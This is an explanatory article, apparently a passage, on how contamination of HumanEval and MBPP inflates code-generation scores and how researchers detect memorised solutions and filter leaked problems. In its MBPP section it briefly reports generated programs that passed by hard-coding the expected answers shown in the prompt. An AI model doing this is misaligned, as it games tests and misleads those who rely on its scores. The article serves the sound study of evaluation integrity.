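# Benchmark contamination in code generation: whether HumanEval+, MBPP+ and paraphrased variants reveal memorised solutions

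## HumanEval, MBPP and how a code benchmark is scored

HumanEval and MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) are benchmarks of short Python exercises that measure how well a large language model writes code. A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. Much of that text is program code, so a model can continue the description of a function with the function itself. For each exercise, the model writes a program, and a computer runs it against prepared tests. The score is the share of exercises on which every test passes.

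Both collections date from the summer of 2021 and are now too easy for the strongest models. According to Klu's glossary entry *humaneval benchmark*, by October 2026 developers of frontier models reported HumanEval only for base models (models not yet trained to be assistants), if they reported it at all. Researchers still use it in experiments. For example, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) scored five OpenAI models on HumanEval+, a version with many more tests per problem.

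The exercises and answers in an old public benchmark have been on the open web for years, and developers train models on the open web. A model trained on an exercise and its answer might pass the tests by reproducing that answer. Researchers have therefore added tests, reworded or damaged the descriptions, or changed the tasks so that the old answers no longer work, and then checked whether scores fall.

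### What the problems look like

HumanEval has 164 problems. The model sees the opening of a Python function: its name and inputs (the signature), followed by a description in plain English with an example or two (the docstring). Problem 13, as OpenAI published it, has this signature:

```python
def greatest_common_divisor(a: int, b: int) -> int:
```

The docstring asks for "a greatest common divisor of two integers a and b" and gives two examples: the answer for 3 and 5 is 1, and the answer for 25 and 15 is 5. The model has to write the rest. Each problem also comes with a canonical solution, the reference program that its author wrote:

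```python
    while b:
        a, b = b, a % b
    return a
```

This is Euclid's algorithm. It replaces the pair of numbers with the smaller one and the remainder of the division, over and over, until the remainder is zero. For 144 and 60 the pairs run (60, 24), (24, 12), (12, 0), and the answer is 12. The model never sees the canonical solution, and its own program need not look anything like it. The program only has to get through four tests. One of them is the line `assert candidate(144, 60) == 12`, in which `candidate` stands for the model's function, and the other three have the same form:

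| First number | Second number | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 49 | 14 | 7 |
| 144 | 60 | 12 |

An `assert` line halts the run with an error if the statement after it is false, so one wrong answer fails the whole problem. Problems have 7.7 tests on average, but problem 29, on filtering words by their first letters, has two. Problem 31, on prime numbers, has thirteen, though seven of those repeat examples from the docstring in the prompt and one checks the number 11 a second time.

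MBPP is larger and plainer, with 974 problems. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, aimed them at entry-level programmers. A problem consists of a one-sentence task, a solution and three tests. Here is task 2, from the dataset card, Hugging Face's *Mostly Basic Python Problems*:

```python
# Write a function to find the shared elements from the given two lists.

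def similar_elements(test_tup1, test_tup2):
    res = tuple(set(test_tup1) & set(test_tup2))
    return (res)
```

Its three tests call `similar_elements` by name, each time on two groups of numbers, and compare the result with the right answer:

| First group | Second group | Shared elements |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 5, 6) | (5, 7, 4, 10) | 4 and 5 |
| (1, 2, 3, 4) | (5, 4, 3, 7) | 3 and 4 |
| (11, 12, 14, 13) | (17, 15, 14, 13) | 13 and 14 |

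The task sentence leaves out the function's name and refers to lists, while the tests use tuples (a different Python type). The model therefore needs the tests to know what to write, and Austin and colleagues put all three in the prompt. Because the prompt then contains the expected answers, a program can pass by hard-coding them, and they found programs that did this.

Three tests are also a weak check. Task 1 asks for the minimum-cost path through a grid, and its second and third test grids are the first grid with one and two added to every entry. The canonical solution uses a fixed three-by-three table and would crash on a path that led beyond it, but none of the tests includes such a path.

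MBPP has 974 problems. Most people report scores on the 500 in its test set, and the rest are used for training, tuning and worked examples. Austin and colleagues also checked part of the collection by hand and fixed unclear descriptions, which left a cleaner subset of 426 problems (the released file has 427).

### What the authors did about training overlap

The authors of both benchmarks saw the danger that a model might already know the answers, and they dealt with it differently.

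Partly because of this danger, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) built HumanEval for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They needed it to test Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub, the largest site for sharing software. GitHub already held more than ten public repositories of solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site whose problems made up part of APPS, the obvious benchmark at the time. So engineers and researchers at OpenAI wrote all 164 HumanEval problems by hand.

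The published benchmark also can't have been in Codex's GitHub data, because OpenAI collected that data in May 2020 and the paper came out in July 2021. But writing a problem by hand doesn't make it new, and Chen and colleagues acknowledged in a figure caption that they could not guarantee novelty. One problem can be solved with Euclid's algorithm, which is more than two thousand years old. Problem 23 asks for the length of a string, and its canonical solution is a single call to a built-in Python function. Problem 17 involves decoding an invented notation for musical notes, and probably few people had written that program before. Writing problems by hand therefore protects against contamination far better for problems like 17 than for problems like 23.

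The main text of the paper describes no search of the training data that would show how many of the 164 problems are like problem 23. It does report that under 0.1% of generated code appeared to match snippets from the training data, and that the matches were common idioms of the language. But that figure covers Codex's output in general and counts only code that looks identical, so it excludes a familiar algorithm written with different variable names.

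Chen and colleagues also trained a version called Codex-S on some 10,000 problems from contest and interview-preparation sites and about 40,000 functions from open-source projects, all laid out in the same format as HumanEval. The share of HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt rose from 28.8% to 37.7%. The model may have become better at writing small self-contained functions, but it may also have seen some of HumanEval's easier tasks in training, since one would expect to find them on interview-preparation sites. Nobody can say how much each explanation contributed without searching the training data for those tasks.

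Google crowdsourced MBPP internally. The dataset card describes it as created from scratch. That is true of the collection but less clearly true of each solution, because the workers could consult the internet. A solution might therefore resemble a web page that was also in a model's training data.

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Austin and colleagues did look for overlap. They searched their models' training data for the lines of code in each of the 974 solutions. They found more than half of the lines for 32 problems (3.3%), and only one or two matching lines for 91.5% of problems. This is only partly reassuring, because one line is a third of the `similar_elements` solution, and line-by-line matching misses copies with renamed variables. The check also covered only the training data for Google's own models in 2021, not the data for models that other developers trained after both benchmarks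 had become public. The dataset card for OpenAI's HumanEval has a warning that future collections of GitHub code will probably include the problems, because they are on GitHub.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

Earlier work often graded generated code by its resemblance to a reference answer, commonly using BLEU, a machine-translation metric that measures overlapping word sequences. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often got higher BLEU scores than right ones. A correct program can also be written in many ways, and a grader that compares text will mark down most of them. Chen and colleagues therefore ran the code instead. OpenAI's scoring program, *human eval*, executes each answer against the tests and labels it passed, failed or timed out.

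This was a sensible choice, but it affects the study of contamination because the grader ignores the program's text. A word-for-word copy of the canonical solution gets the same mark as a correct program that nobody has written before.

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over all problems. When *k* is 1 it is simply the chance of success at the first attempt. Models choose their words partly at random, so one attempt per problem gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem, which makes 32,800 programs for the whole of HumanEval, and calculated pass@k from the number that were correct. If *n* is the number of samples for a problem and *c* the number of correct ones, then

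$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over problems of}\left[\,1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\,\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* samples that contain only failures. Subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one success.

Suppose a benchmark has three problems and the model writes five programs for each. All five are correct on problem A, two on B, and none on C.

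| Problem | Correct out of 5 | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| C | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Only B needs a calculation. Its five programs make ten possible pairs. Three of the programs are wrong, so three of the ten pairs contain only wrong programs. The other seven contain at least one correct program, so pass@2 is 0.70. Using the 60% failure rate to calculate 1 − 0.6² gives 0.64 instead. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut gives a figure that is too low on average, because the 60% is itself an estimate from a few samples.

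Large values of *k* make a model look better than its typical output. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval at pass@1 and 72.3% at pass@100. One of the problems that Chen and colleagues print had a success rate of 0.005, or one program in two hundred, but a hundred independent attempts at it have about a 39% chance of at least one success. Pass@100 is useful to someone who has tests to pick out the correct program, but pass@1 better describes what the model normally writes, so it is the more informative figure here.

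Most recent work doesn't draw 200 samples. Jadhav and colleagues collected one answer per problem and, for their standard models, set the temperature (the amount of randomness in the model's choices) to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next token. Pass@1 is then the number of problems solved divided by 164, and a single problem changes it by 0.6 percentage points. A difference of two or three points between two HumanEval scores is therefore only three to five problems.

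### Contamination, exposure and functional generalisation

Three terms are needed to discuss where a score comes from.

*Contamination* is the presence of benchmark problems, their solutions or close versions of either in a model's training data. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, 2024) uses a similar definition. The term describes only the data, so a contaminated model may or may not have learned anything from the overlap.

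*Exposure* is how closely and how often the solution to a given problem appears in the training data, and it can differ between problems in the same benchmark. Riddell and colleagues searched The Stack, a large public collection of source code, and found a near-copy of one MBPP solution, a program that finds the fewest square numbers adding up to a given total. Nearly all of it had been turned into comments, so it no longer ran, but it would still have been part of a model's training data. For another MBPP problem, on whether all the numbers in a collection are different, they found a program with the same structure that was written for a different purpose, to check a property of graphs. Both cases count as exposure, though the first would probably help a model more with its MBPP problem.

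*Functional generalisation* is writing a correct program for a problem whose solution was not in the training data. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand to measure this. What counts as a memorised solution is hard to define, because a model can see a solution in training and still be able to solve the problem without it.

A model that passes 131 of HumanEval's 164 problems has a pass@1 of 80%, whether it worked out all 131 programs or recalled fifty of them from GitHub and worked out the rest. The question is how much of such a score comes from recall, and whether altering the problems can reveal that.

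## What counts as a memorised solution

A model has memorised a solution if it writes a program that appeared in its training data and would not have written that program otherwise. This definition is counterfactual because it compares the model with a hypothetical one trained identically but without that solution.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned the idea into a measurement. For a piece of text *x*,

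$$\text{mem}(x) = \left[\text{average performance on } x \text{ of models trained with } x\right] - \left[\text{average performance on } x \text{ of models trained without } x\right]$$

For each collection of documents, 400 small models were trained, each on a random quarter of the collection, so about 100 models had seen any given document and about 300 had not. A model's performance was the share of tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes) that it predicted correctly.

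For a benchmark problem, performance can be the chance that the model writes the solution at one attempt. These figures are invented:

| Problem | Trained with the solution | Trained without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the numbers from 1 to n | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Decode an invented musical notation | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| A long task that the model can't manage | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

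Only the musical problem shows much memorisation, and even there the model would have succeeded in three of ten attempts without having seen the solution. Having seen it accounts for two thirds of the model's successes on that problem, but nobody can tell which ones.

The imaginary model must also have been trained without any copy of the solution. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found low scores for templated documents with many near-copies, because a model trained without one copy learns the text from the others. The result depends heavily on what counts as a copy. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted them from the training data and trained the model again from scratch. When they deleted only exact copies, the new model still completed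 about 40% of the passages. When they also deleted text that shared shorter stretches with the passages, it completed about 1%. Passages that could still be completed after deletion had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data or followed a predictable pattern, such as counting.

### Contamination, overfitting, idioms and brittleness

A model can be contaminated without having memorised any solutions. A model overfits when it does better, on average, on its training examples than on new examples of the same kind. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found this in *Generalization or Memorization* when they further trained CodeLlama, an open code model, on HumanEval. Its score on HumanEval kept rising while its score on similar problems stalled and even fell. Such a model has very probably memorised some solutions, but we can't tell which ones from its average scores.

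Programs can also look alike because programmers call the same library functions and use the same standard algorithms. For this reason, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn against treating similarity alone as memorisation in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*. They call memorisation harmful only when a model keeps using the old solution after the task has changed, and they measure this with a Harmful Memorization Index. They make no claim about what the training data contained.

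Brittleness to wording is also distinct from memorisation. A model that has never seen a problem may fail when it is rephrased, while one that has memorised the answer may still succeed. In one example from *LogitTrace* (2025), a model answered a question correctly in its original form, after rephrasing, and when given only a few keywords, from which it wrote out a full chain of reasoning. That looks like recall, though a capable model might guess a familiar type of question from its keywords. If it was recall, a rephrasing test would have missed it.

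### Hard cases

HumanEval problem 60 asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. Its canonical solution is one line:

```python
    return sum(range(n + 1))
```

A model trained on HumanEval may well write the exact reference solution to problem 60, but so may a model that has never seen HumanEval, because most Python programmers would solve it this way. The solution therefore doesn't count as memorised, even if it matches character for character. It doesn't count as functional generalisation either, since it was in the training data. A pass on problem 60 shows that the model knows basic Python, but isn't evidence of recall or generalisation.

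The experiment with 400 models fits this. Text that was easy to predict tended to have low memorisation scores, because models did well on it whether or not they had seen it. The hardest text also scored low, because even the models that had seen it failed to learn it. Scores were highest for text of intermediate difficulty. The models were small, and the text was ordinary web pages, news and Wikipedia. If code behaves the same way, most of HumanEval's memorised solutions should be of intermediate difficulty.

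A model that saw a solution in training but still gets the problem wrong hasn't memorised the solution under the definition, because it doesn't produce it, though it may have memorised parts. *E2E-SWE* (2026) is a benchmark of 186 tasks in which a model builds a whole codebase modelled on a public GitHub repository. It measures, among other things, the share of 12-token sequences in the model's code that also occur in the original. That share exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks for each of three Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8), and on none for eight other models. Even with heavy overlap, the three models were far from certain to solve the task, and fragments recalled in a failed attempt don't raise a score.

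A program can pass a benchmark's tests and still be wrong. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) includes ChatGPT's answer to HumanEval problem 58, which asks for the sorted common elements of two lists. The program sorts the elements and then turns them into a set, a Python type that doesn't keep order, but HumanEval's few tests don't expose the mistake. Whether the program is correct doesn't settle whether ChatGPT memorised it, so the answer might be recalled or original.

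Liu, Xia and colleagues also found that some of HumanEval's canonical solutions are wrong. A model repeating one of those errors would be better evidence of recall than a model reproducing a correct solution, because independent programmers are more likely to write the same correct code than to make the same mistake. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) looked for repeated errors in real Java projects. They gave seven models the code leading up to a line that had once contained a bug and had them write that line. On average, 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical bug, and for GPT-4o it was 82.61%.

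Repeating a known bug suggests memorisation, but a model can also make the same mistake independently. In one example from Guo and colleagues, GPT-3.5 repeated a line that used the variable `p1` where the programmer had needed `p2`. A model could make that mistake by copying nearby code, without having seen the bug. Guo and colleagues had no comparison model that hadn't seen the buggy code, so they couldn't tell how many of the matches arose this way.

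### Comparing programs with the canonical solution

Because few researchers can train a second model without HumanEval in its training data, many look for signs of memorisation in the original model's output. The simplest sign is a close match with the canonical solution.

Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fault in our Stars*, searched for such matches with NiCad, a program that detects copied code (clones). Type 1 clones are identical apart from layout and comments. Type 2 clones may also differ in names, constants and data types. Type 3 clones may also have statements added, removed or changed, and the researchers allowed a difference of up to 30%. Five models each wrote 20 programs per HumanEval problem from the original prompt, and another 20 from a version in which the researchers had corrected faults such as spelling errors and inconsistent formatting.

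Here are the results for four of the models, with clones counted out of 164 problems. Each type includes the stricter ones.

| Model | Solved at first attempt | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 3, corrected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 24.9% | 4 | 11 | 32 | 42 |
| CodeGen-2.5 | 6.6% | 1 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| StarCoder | 3.5% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SantaCoder | 0.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Siddiq and colleagues concluded that HumanEval had contaminated the training data of GPT-3.5 and CodeGen-2.5. But the models that wrote more clones of the canonical solutions also solved more problems, and a program has to be roughly right before it can resemble the canonical one.

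The results on the corrected prompts also suggest that clone counts may largely reflect how well each model understood the task. Siddiq and colleagues write that these prompts produced no more clones than the originals, but GPT-3.5's Type 3 clones rose from 32 to 42, and its pass@1 rose from 24.9% to 27.5%. CodeGen-2.5 had fewer clones on the corrected prompts, and its pass@1 fell from 6.6% to 3.9%.

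Siddiq and colleagues acknowledge that some problems, such as adding up an array, have essentially one solution. NiCad ignores code shorter than five lines. This excludes one-liners, for which a match would mean little, but it also means that the tool can't detect short solutions that a model has memorised. For example, it ignores the solution for the greatest common divisor, which has four lines including its signature.

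### The spread of repeated samples

Dong and colleagues tested for memorisation without using a canonical solution. Their test, CDD (Contamination Detection via output Distribution), assumes that a model that has memorised an answer will keep giving it, even when its word choices are partly random.

For each problem, the model writes one program at temperature zero, which serves as the reference, and 50 more at temperature 0.8. The test counts the token edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions) that separate each sample from the reference. The *peakedness* is the share of samples that are very close:

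$$\text{Peak} = \frac{\text{number of samples within } \alpha \cdot l \text{ edits of the reference}}{\text{number of samples}}$$

Here *l* is the length of the longest sample, capped at 100 tokens, and *α* is 0.05, so a close sample differs by at most five edits. The test flags a problem as contaminated if peakedness is above 0.01, so one close sample out of 50 is enough.

Dong and colleagues checked the test by training models on HumanEval, so they knew which models were contaminated. On code, CDD was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the best rival method and about 50% for guessing.

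The researchers then tested their method on two 2023 versions of ChatGPT, with stricter settings that flagged a problem only if more than a fifth of the samples were identical to the reference. For comparison, they used a rewritten HumanEval with new function signatures, new example tests and descriptions in German, French and Chinese. They also used 90 easy Codeforces problems newer than ChatGPT's training data.

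| Problems | Solved, June version | Flagged, June version | Solved, November version | Flagged, November version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 61.3% | 23.8% | 72.5% | 41.5% |
| Rewritten HumanEval | 43.0% | 9.8% | 46.8% | 11.0% |
| New Codeforces problems | 6.2% | 0% | 7.9% | 0% |

Dong and colleagues took this as strong evidence that ChatGPT was trained on HumanEval. It may well have been, but the flags again rise and fall with the share of problems solved. A model that doesn't know how to solve a contest problem will probably write something different each time, so the zeros for Codeforces would be unsurprising even if ChatGPT had seen those problems. The rewritten prompts are a fairer comparison because they describe the same tasks, but ChatGPT also understood them less well.

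CDD can also miss contamination. In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Sela (2026) trained small models of 70 to 410 million parameters on HumanEval problems, repeating some problems up to ten times. With a training method that adjusted only about 0.2% of the largest model's parameters, CDD was right 50–53% of the time, which is about chance. A test based on perplexity (how improbable a text is according to the model) was right 67% of the time after ten repeats. Training had therefore changed the models' probabilities without making them consistently produce one answer.

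Sela counts it as a failure that CDD did not flag models that had seen the problems without memorising the solutions. It is a failure to detect contamination, but a test for memorisation should not flag those models. However, a strong model can also settle on one answer to a problem it has never seen, which CDD could wrongly flag as memorisation.

### Why short programs are the hardest to judge

Dong and colleagues motivate their test with a calculation. If a model gives each token an average probability of 0.95, the chance of repeating the same 100 tokens is about half a percent, so repetition suggests memory. The result depends heavily on the length of the program and the model's confidence:

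| Average probability per token | 10 tokens | 54 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 58% | 37% |

Siddiq and colleagues count an average of 54 tokens in HumanEval's canonical solutions. A model that assigns 99% probability to each token will reproduce a program of that length more than half the time, and it could be that confident because the task is easy rather than because it memorised the solution.

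A match therefore means little without knowing how often the model matches text it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured this with OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data are public. Given the beginning of a Wikipedia passage, the model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of passages in its training data. It did so about 24% as often for similar passages outside its training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent recall was ordinary predictability. Cooper and colleagues recommend claiming memorisation only for a text that scores higher than nearly all comparable unseen texts.

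For HumanEval, the matched texts would be new problems that are equally short and easy. These are hard to find because somebody has probably already published almost any useful function of one to three lines. The comparison is much more practical for longer or more unusual programs.

In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) compared saved versions of open models from before and after a late stage of training. They selected functions with distinctive logic from that stage's training data and had both versions write each function from its signature and the code before it. Coding agents then ran the original and the new programs on about ten inputs. A function counted as functionally memorised if the later version's program matched the original's behaviour on at least 80% of inputs, its text was not close to the original, and the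 earlier version's program did not match the behaviour.

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met all three conditions. For the largest model, text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions whose behaviour the later version reproduced. In one case, the model kept the logic of a function with hard-coded values for particular cities but restructured the code. Of the programs that text comparison did flag, 66.9% did not behave like the original. The earlier version is an imperfect stand-in for a model trained on everything except the one function, because the extra training may also have made the later version a better programmer. The rates don't carry over to HumanEval, whose problems were not chosen for distinctive logic.

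### Is there a line between recall and generalisation?

One objection to classifying solutions as memorised or not is that recall and generalisation form a continuum. There is good evidence for this. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that the parts of a network that reproduced memorised noisy examples largely overlapped with the parts that solved new ones, and that memorisation seemed to build on the mechanisms for generalisation.

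Meeus and colleagues' data raise the same problem. The training data contained, on average, 83 functions similar in meaning to each Python function that their largest model reproduced in behaviour but not in text, against about 14 for each function that it did not reproduce. A model that has seen 83 versions of a function may have learned an abstract method from them, as we would want a programmer to do.

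The counterfactual definition doesn't need a line between memorised and unmemorised solutions. It measures how much having seen a solution raises the model's probability of passing. This difference can take any value from zero to nearly one, and the definition requires no assumption about what happens inside the network. Averaged over all 164 HumanEval problems, the difference is the part of pass@1 due to having seen the solutions. This average is meaningful even if no single program is purely recalled.

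Whether a solution counts as memorised depends on which training data we imagine the model had not seen. If it had missed only the published HumanEval solution for the greatest common divisor, it would still know Euclid's algorithm from textbooks and would pass. If it had missed every program that uses the algorithm, it might fail. People use HumanEval to predict how a model will do on new tasks, which may also call for Euclid's algorithm. This suggests that the imagined training data should include general knowledge of the algorithm but exclude the benchmark's own solutions and close copies of them, because new tasks won't come with those.

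Measuring the difference directly is much harder because it requires access to the training data and retraining the model without the solutions. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this approach as computationally demanding and less practical. For a commercial model, only the developer could make this measurement.

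## How problems written by hand end up in training data

After OpenAI published its handwritten HumanEval problems, people copied them to sites where developers collect training data. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) describes three sources of contamination: benchmark problems in the training data, training data written by other models, and repeated choice between models by their benchmark scores. Most developers now try to filter leaked problems out of their data, although the usual filters miss reworded ones. Filtering doesn't help when developers choose models by their scores, because this can cause contamination even if the data contains no benchmark text.

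### Copies of the benchmark

HumanEval is small enough to paste into any project that tests a model. In 2024 Matton and colleagues searched GitHub for text from each of its 164 prompts. They found every prompt at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Many hits were exact duplicates, which suggests that people copied the whole benchmark.

Developers who gather code from GitHub will therefore gather HumanEval too, unless they remove it. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) cites OpenAI's finding that 25% of HumanEval overlapped with GPT-4's training data. Copies can also come from ready-made training datasets, some of which include test problems from public benchmarks. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists this among the routes its developers had to guard against.

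Testing a model can also leak the problems. Someone who runs HumanEval on a commercial model sends all 164 prompts to the company that owns it. If the company samples real usage, has people annotate it and trains its next model on the result, the prompts can end up in the training data, perhaps reworded or reformatted.

Matton and colleagues support this with a small experiment in which they gave an unnamed commercial model the opening words of some HumanEval prompts and had it continue. One fragment contained the function name `is_happy` and the words "Your task is to check if the str". The model's continuation defined a happy string as one with at least three letters in which every three consecutive letters are distinct. Nobody could guess that definition from the fragment, so the model had almost certainly seen the prompt.

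The other completions are less impressive. For `count_upper`, the model correctly described counting uppercase vowels but left out the condition that they must be at even positions. The request had also named HumanEval as the source of the text. The experiment can't show how the prompts got into the training data, either. They might have come from samples of the model's own use or from any of the copies on GitHub.

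### Problems that were already on the web

Some MBPP problems were probably online before MBPP existed. Google let the people who wrote them consult the internet. Dai, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *MHPP* that Google had no step to remove questions taken straight from websites. Reading through the test set, they recognised many problems from open sites such as GeeksforGeeks, which publishes programming tutorials and exercises.

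They then measured the overlap with an automatic tool that searched Bing for text similar to each problem's question and flagged the problem if the token-level similarity to a page exceeded 0.7. The tool flagged 327 of the 500 test problems (65.4%).

This figure means that similar questions were on the web in 2024, not that any model had trained on them. It also covers only the questions. An MBPP worker may have written a new solution to a question that was on GeeksforGeeks, and Austin and colleagues had found few of the solutions in their own training data.

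The 65.4% may also overstate the share of questions taken from the web. MBPP's descriptions average 15.7 words, and a sentence like "Write a function to find the perimeter of a square" will resemble something on the web whoever wrote it. MBPP had also been public for about three years by then, and Dai and colleagues mention no step that excluded copies of it from the search results.

Dai and colleagues ran the same tool on their own new benchmark of 210 problems, and had to replace only six after that check and a manual search. The new problems are not a good control for MBPP's because their descriptions average 167.6 words, more than ten times the length of MBPP's, which makes chance matches much less likely.

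### Training data that models have written

Developers now train models on large amounts of synthetic data, which is text written by a language model. For code, a developer typically collects programming tasks, has a model write solutions and tests, and keeps the solutions that pass. Sometimes a model also writes the tasks. The K2-Horizon developers report that about 10 trillion tokens of their training data were synthetic, and they trained most of their models on 22 trillion tokens.

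A benchmark can get into model-written training data if the model has seen the benchmark, or if developers show it benchmark problems as examples to imitate. Evol-instruct, a popular set of about 110,000 coding tasks and answers, contains clear cases of contamination. HumanEval's `x_or_y` problem asks for a function that returns x if n is prime and y otherwise. Its two examples are `x_or_y(7, 34, 12)`, which returns 34, and `x_or_y(15, 8, 5)`, which returns 5. Matton and colleagues found a C++ exercise in evol-instruct with the same function name, a wordier version of the same description, and the same two examples. The six arbitrary inputs would not match by accident, so a person or model must have started from HumanEval.

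Other cases are more doubtful. CodeAlpaca is a set of 20,000 instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model. Yang and colleagues found in it a task to sum all the numbers from 1 to n, and they count this as a rephrased version of HumanEval problem 60. Its solution uses a loop instead of the canonical one-liner. Any model asked for 20,000 programming tasks would probably produce this one, whether or not it had seen HumanEval.

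Matton and colleagues argue that there are only so many short, self-contained programming exercises, so a large enough synthetic dataset may cover most of them without copying any. They also added evol-instruct to the training of Command R, a model made by their employer, Cohere. Its HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%, while its score on new problems they had written stayed the same. Leakage would produce this pattern, but the new problems are also harder, so the result might only mean that training on evol-instruct helps with easy exercises.

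### Translations into other programming languages

A model can learn the answer to a Python problem from a solution in another language. Programmers have translated HumanEval and MBPP into many other languages, most prominently in a collection called MultiPL-E, and these translations spread like the originals. Yang and colleagues found that training on HumanEval solutions in C raised a model's score on the Python problems.

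The translations are more common in some languages than in others. When the K2-Horizon developers scanned their training data, they found 1,144 matches with the JavaScript version of HumanEval, 148 with the Go version, 129 with the C++ version and 2 with the Java version. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), an investigation of leaks in 83 software-engineering benchmarks, found no leakage for three Java translations of HumanEval and MBPP. However, these searches look for the published translations, so they would probably miss a Java program that somebody wrote independently for the same problem, or the C++ version of `x_or_y` in evol-instruct.

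### Choosing models by their benchmark scores

When developers train many versions of a model and pick the one with the best HumanEval score, they fit the model to HumanEval without training on any of it.

Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on HumanEval and reports the best score. If each version has an 80% chance of solving any given problem, luck alone gives their scores on the 164 problems a standard deviation of about three points, and the best of the 20 will score about 86% on average. In practice, versions of one model tend to fail on the same problems, so the effect is smaller. If the developer then tested the chosen version on altered problems, its score would tend to fall back towards 80%, which could look like memorisation even if the model had memorised nothing.

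Matton and colleagues compare the practice to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that worked. They also give the best defence of it, which is that developers may use HumanEval as a practice test if they treat users' experience as the true test. That defence requires the practice test to resemble what users do, and short Python exercises mostly don't.

Developers still use benchmarks in this way, though often less crudely. The K2-Horizon developers chose between three mixtures of training data by predicting each mixture's average score on 13 benchmarks, including HumanEval and MBPP. With so few candidates and so many benchmarks, luck on HumanEval is very unlikely to have decided the choice. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), an audit of the models and data behind other models, found a more direct case in NVIDIA's Nemotron family. A training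 configuration used problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest-style programming, to check progress, and NVIDIA also reported LiveCodeBench-style results as a measure of the models' quality.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's developers use benchmarks to help choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the model). If some benchmark problems have leaked into the training data, the developers might choose the checkpoint that has memorised them best over a better one.

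### Three kinds of filter

The most common filter matches *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. If a training document shares a long enough run with a benchmark problem, the developer removes the document. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and a 50-character overlap for GPT-4.

The developers who describe their method in *daVinci-Dev* (2026) use a graded version. They join each benchmark problem's prompt to its canonical solution, list all the different 13-token runs in the result, and calculate how many of them also occur in a training document:

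$$\text{leakage ratio} = \frac{\text{number of the problem's 13-grams that also occur in the document}}{\text{number of the problem's 13-grams}}$$

A problem of 100 tokens has 88 runs of 13 consecutive tokens, if no run repeats. If a copy differs by one token in the middle, the 13 runs that contain this token no longer match, but the other 75, or 85%, still do. If the copy uses different variable names and this changes at least one token in every run of 13, no run matches, although the program is the same.

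Changing a single word in a problem description can require a completely different program. Matton and colleagues contrast "return true if string is float" with "return true if string is verb", and argue that this makes filters for ordinary text poorly suited to code.

Developers can also compare meanings instead of words. In an *embedding search*, a neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The developer removes every training document whose similarity to a benchmark problem is above some threshold. The threshold is difficult to set because the search misses reworded problems if it is too high and removes many documents that are merely on the same subject if it is too low.

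Yang and colleagues proposed using a *language model as judge* to find versions of benchmark problems in training data. They first use an embedding search to find the training documents most similar to each problem, then have a strong model such as GPT-4 judge whether each document is a version of that problem. The search keeps the number of documents small enough for an expensive model to check.

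### How well the filters find reworded problems

Yang and colleagues tested all three methods on HumanEval in 2023. They made 200 pairs of problems, half of which matched a problem with a rephrased version of it and half of which were random. A language model did the rephrasing, and it could change the coding style, names and implementation but not what the program does. They also tried exact copies and translations into C and JavaScript. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of true matches that a method finds with the share of its reported matches that are correct. A perfect method scores 1, a method that finds no true match scores 0, and random guessing scores 0.5.

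| Method | Exact copies | Rephrased Python | Translated into C | Translated into JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding search (CodeLlama) | 0.966 | 0.903 | 0.438 | 0.503 |
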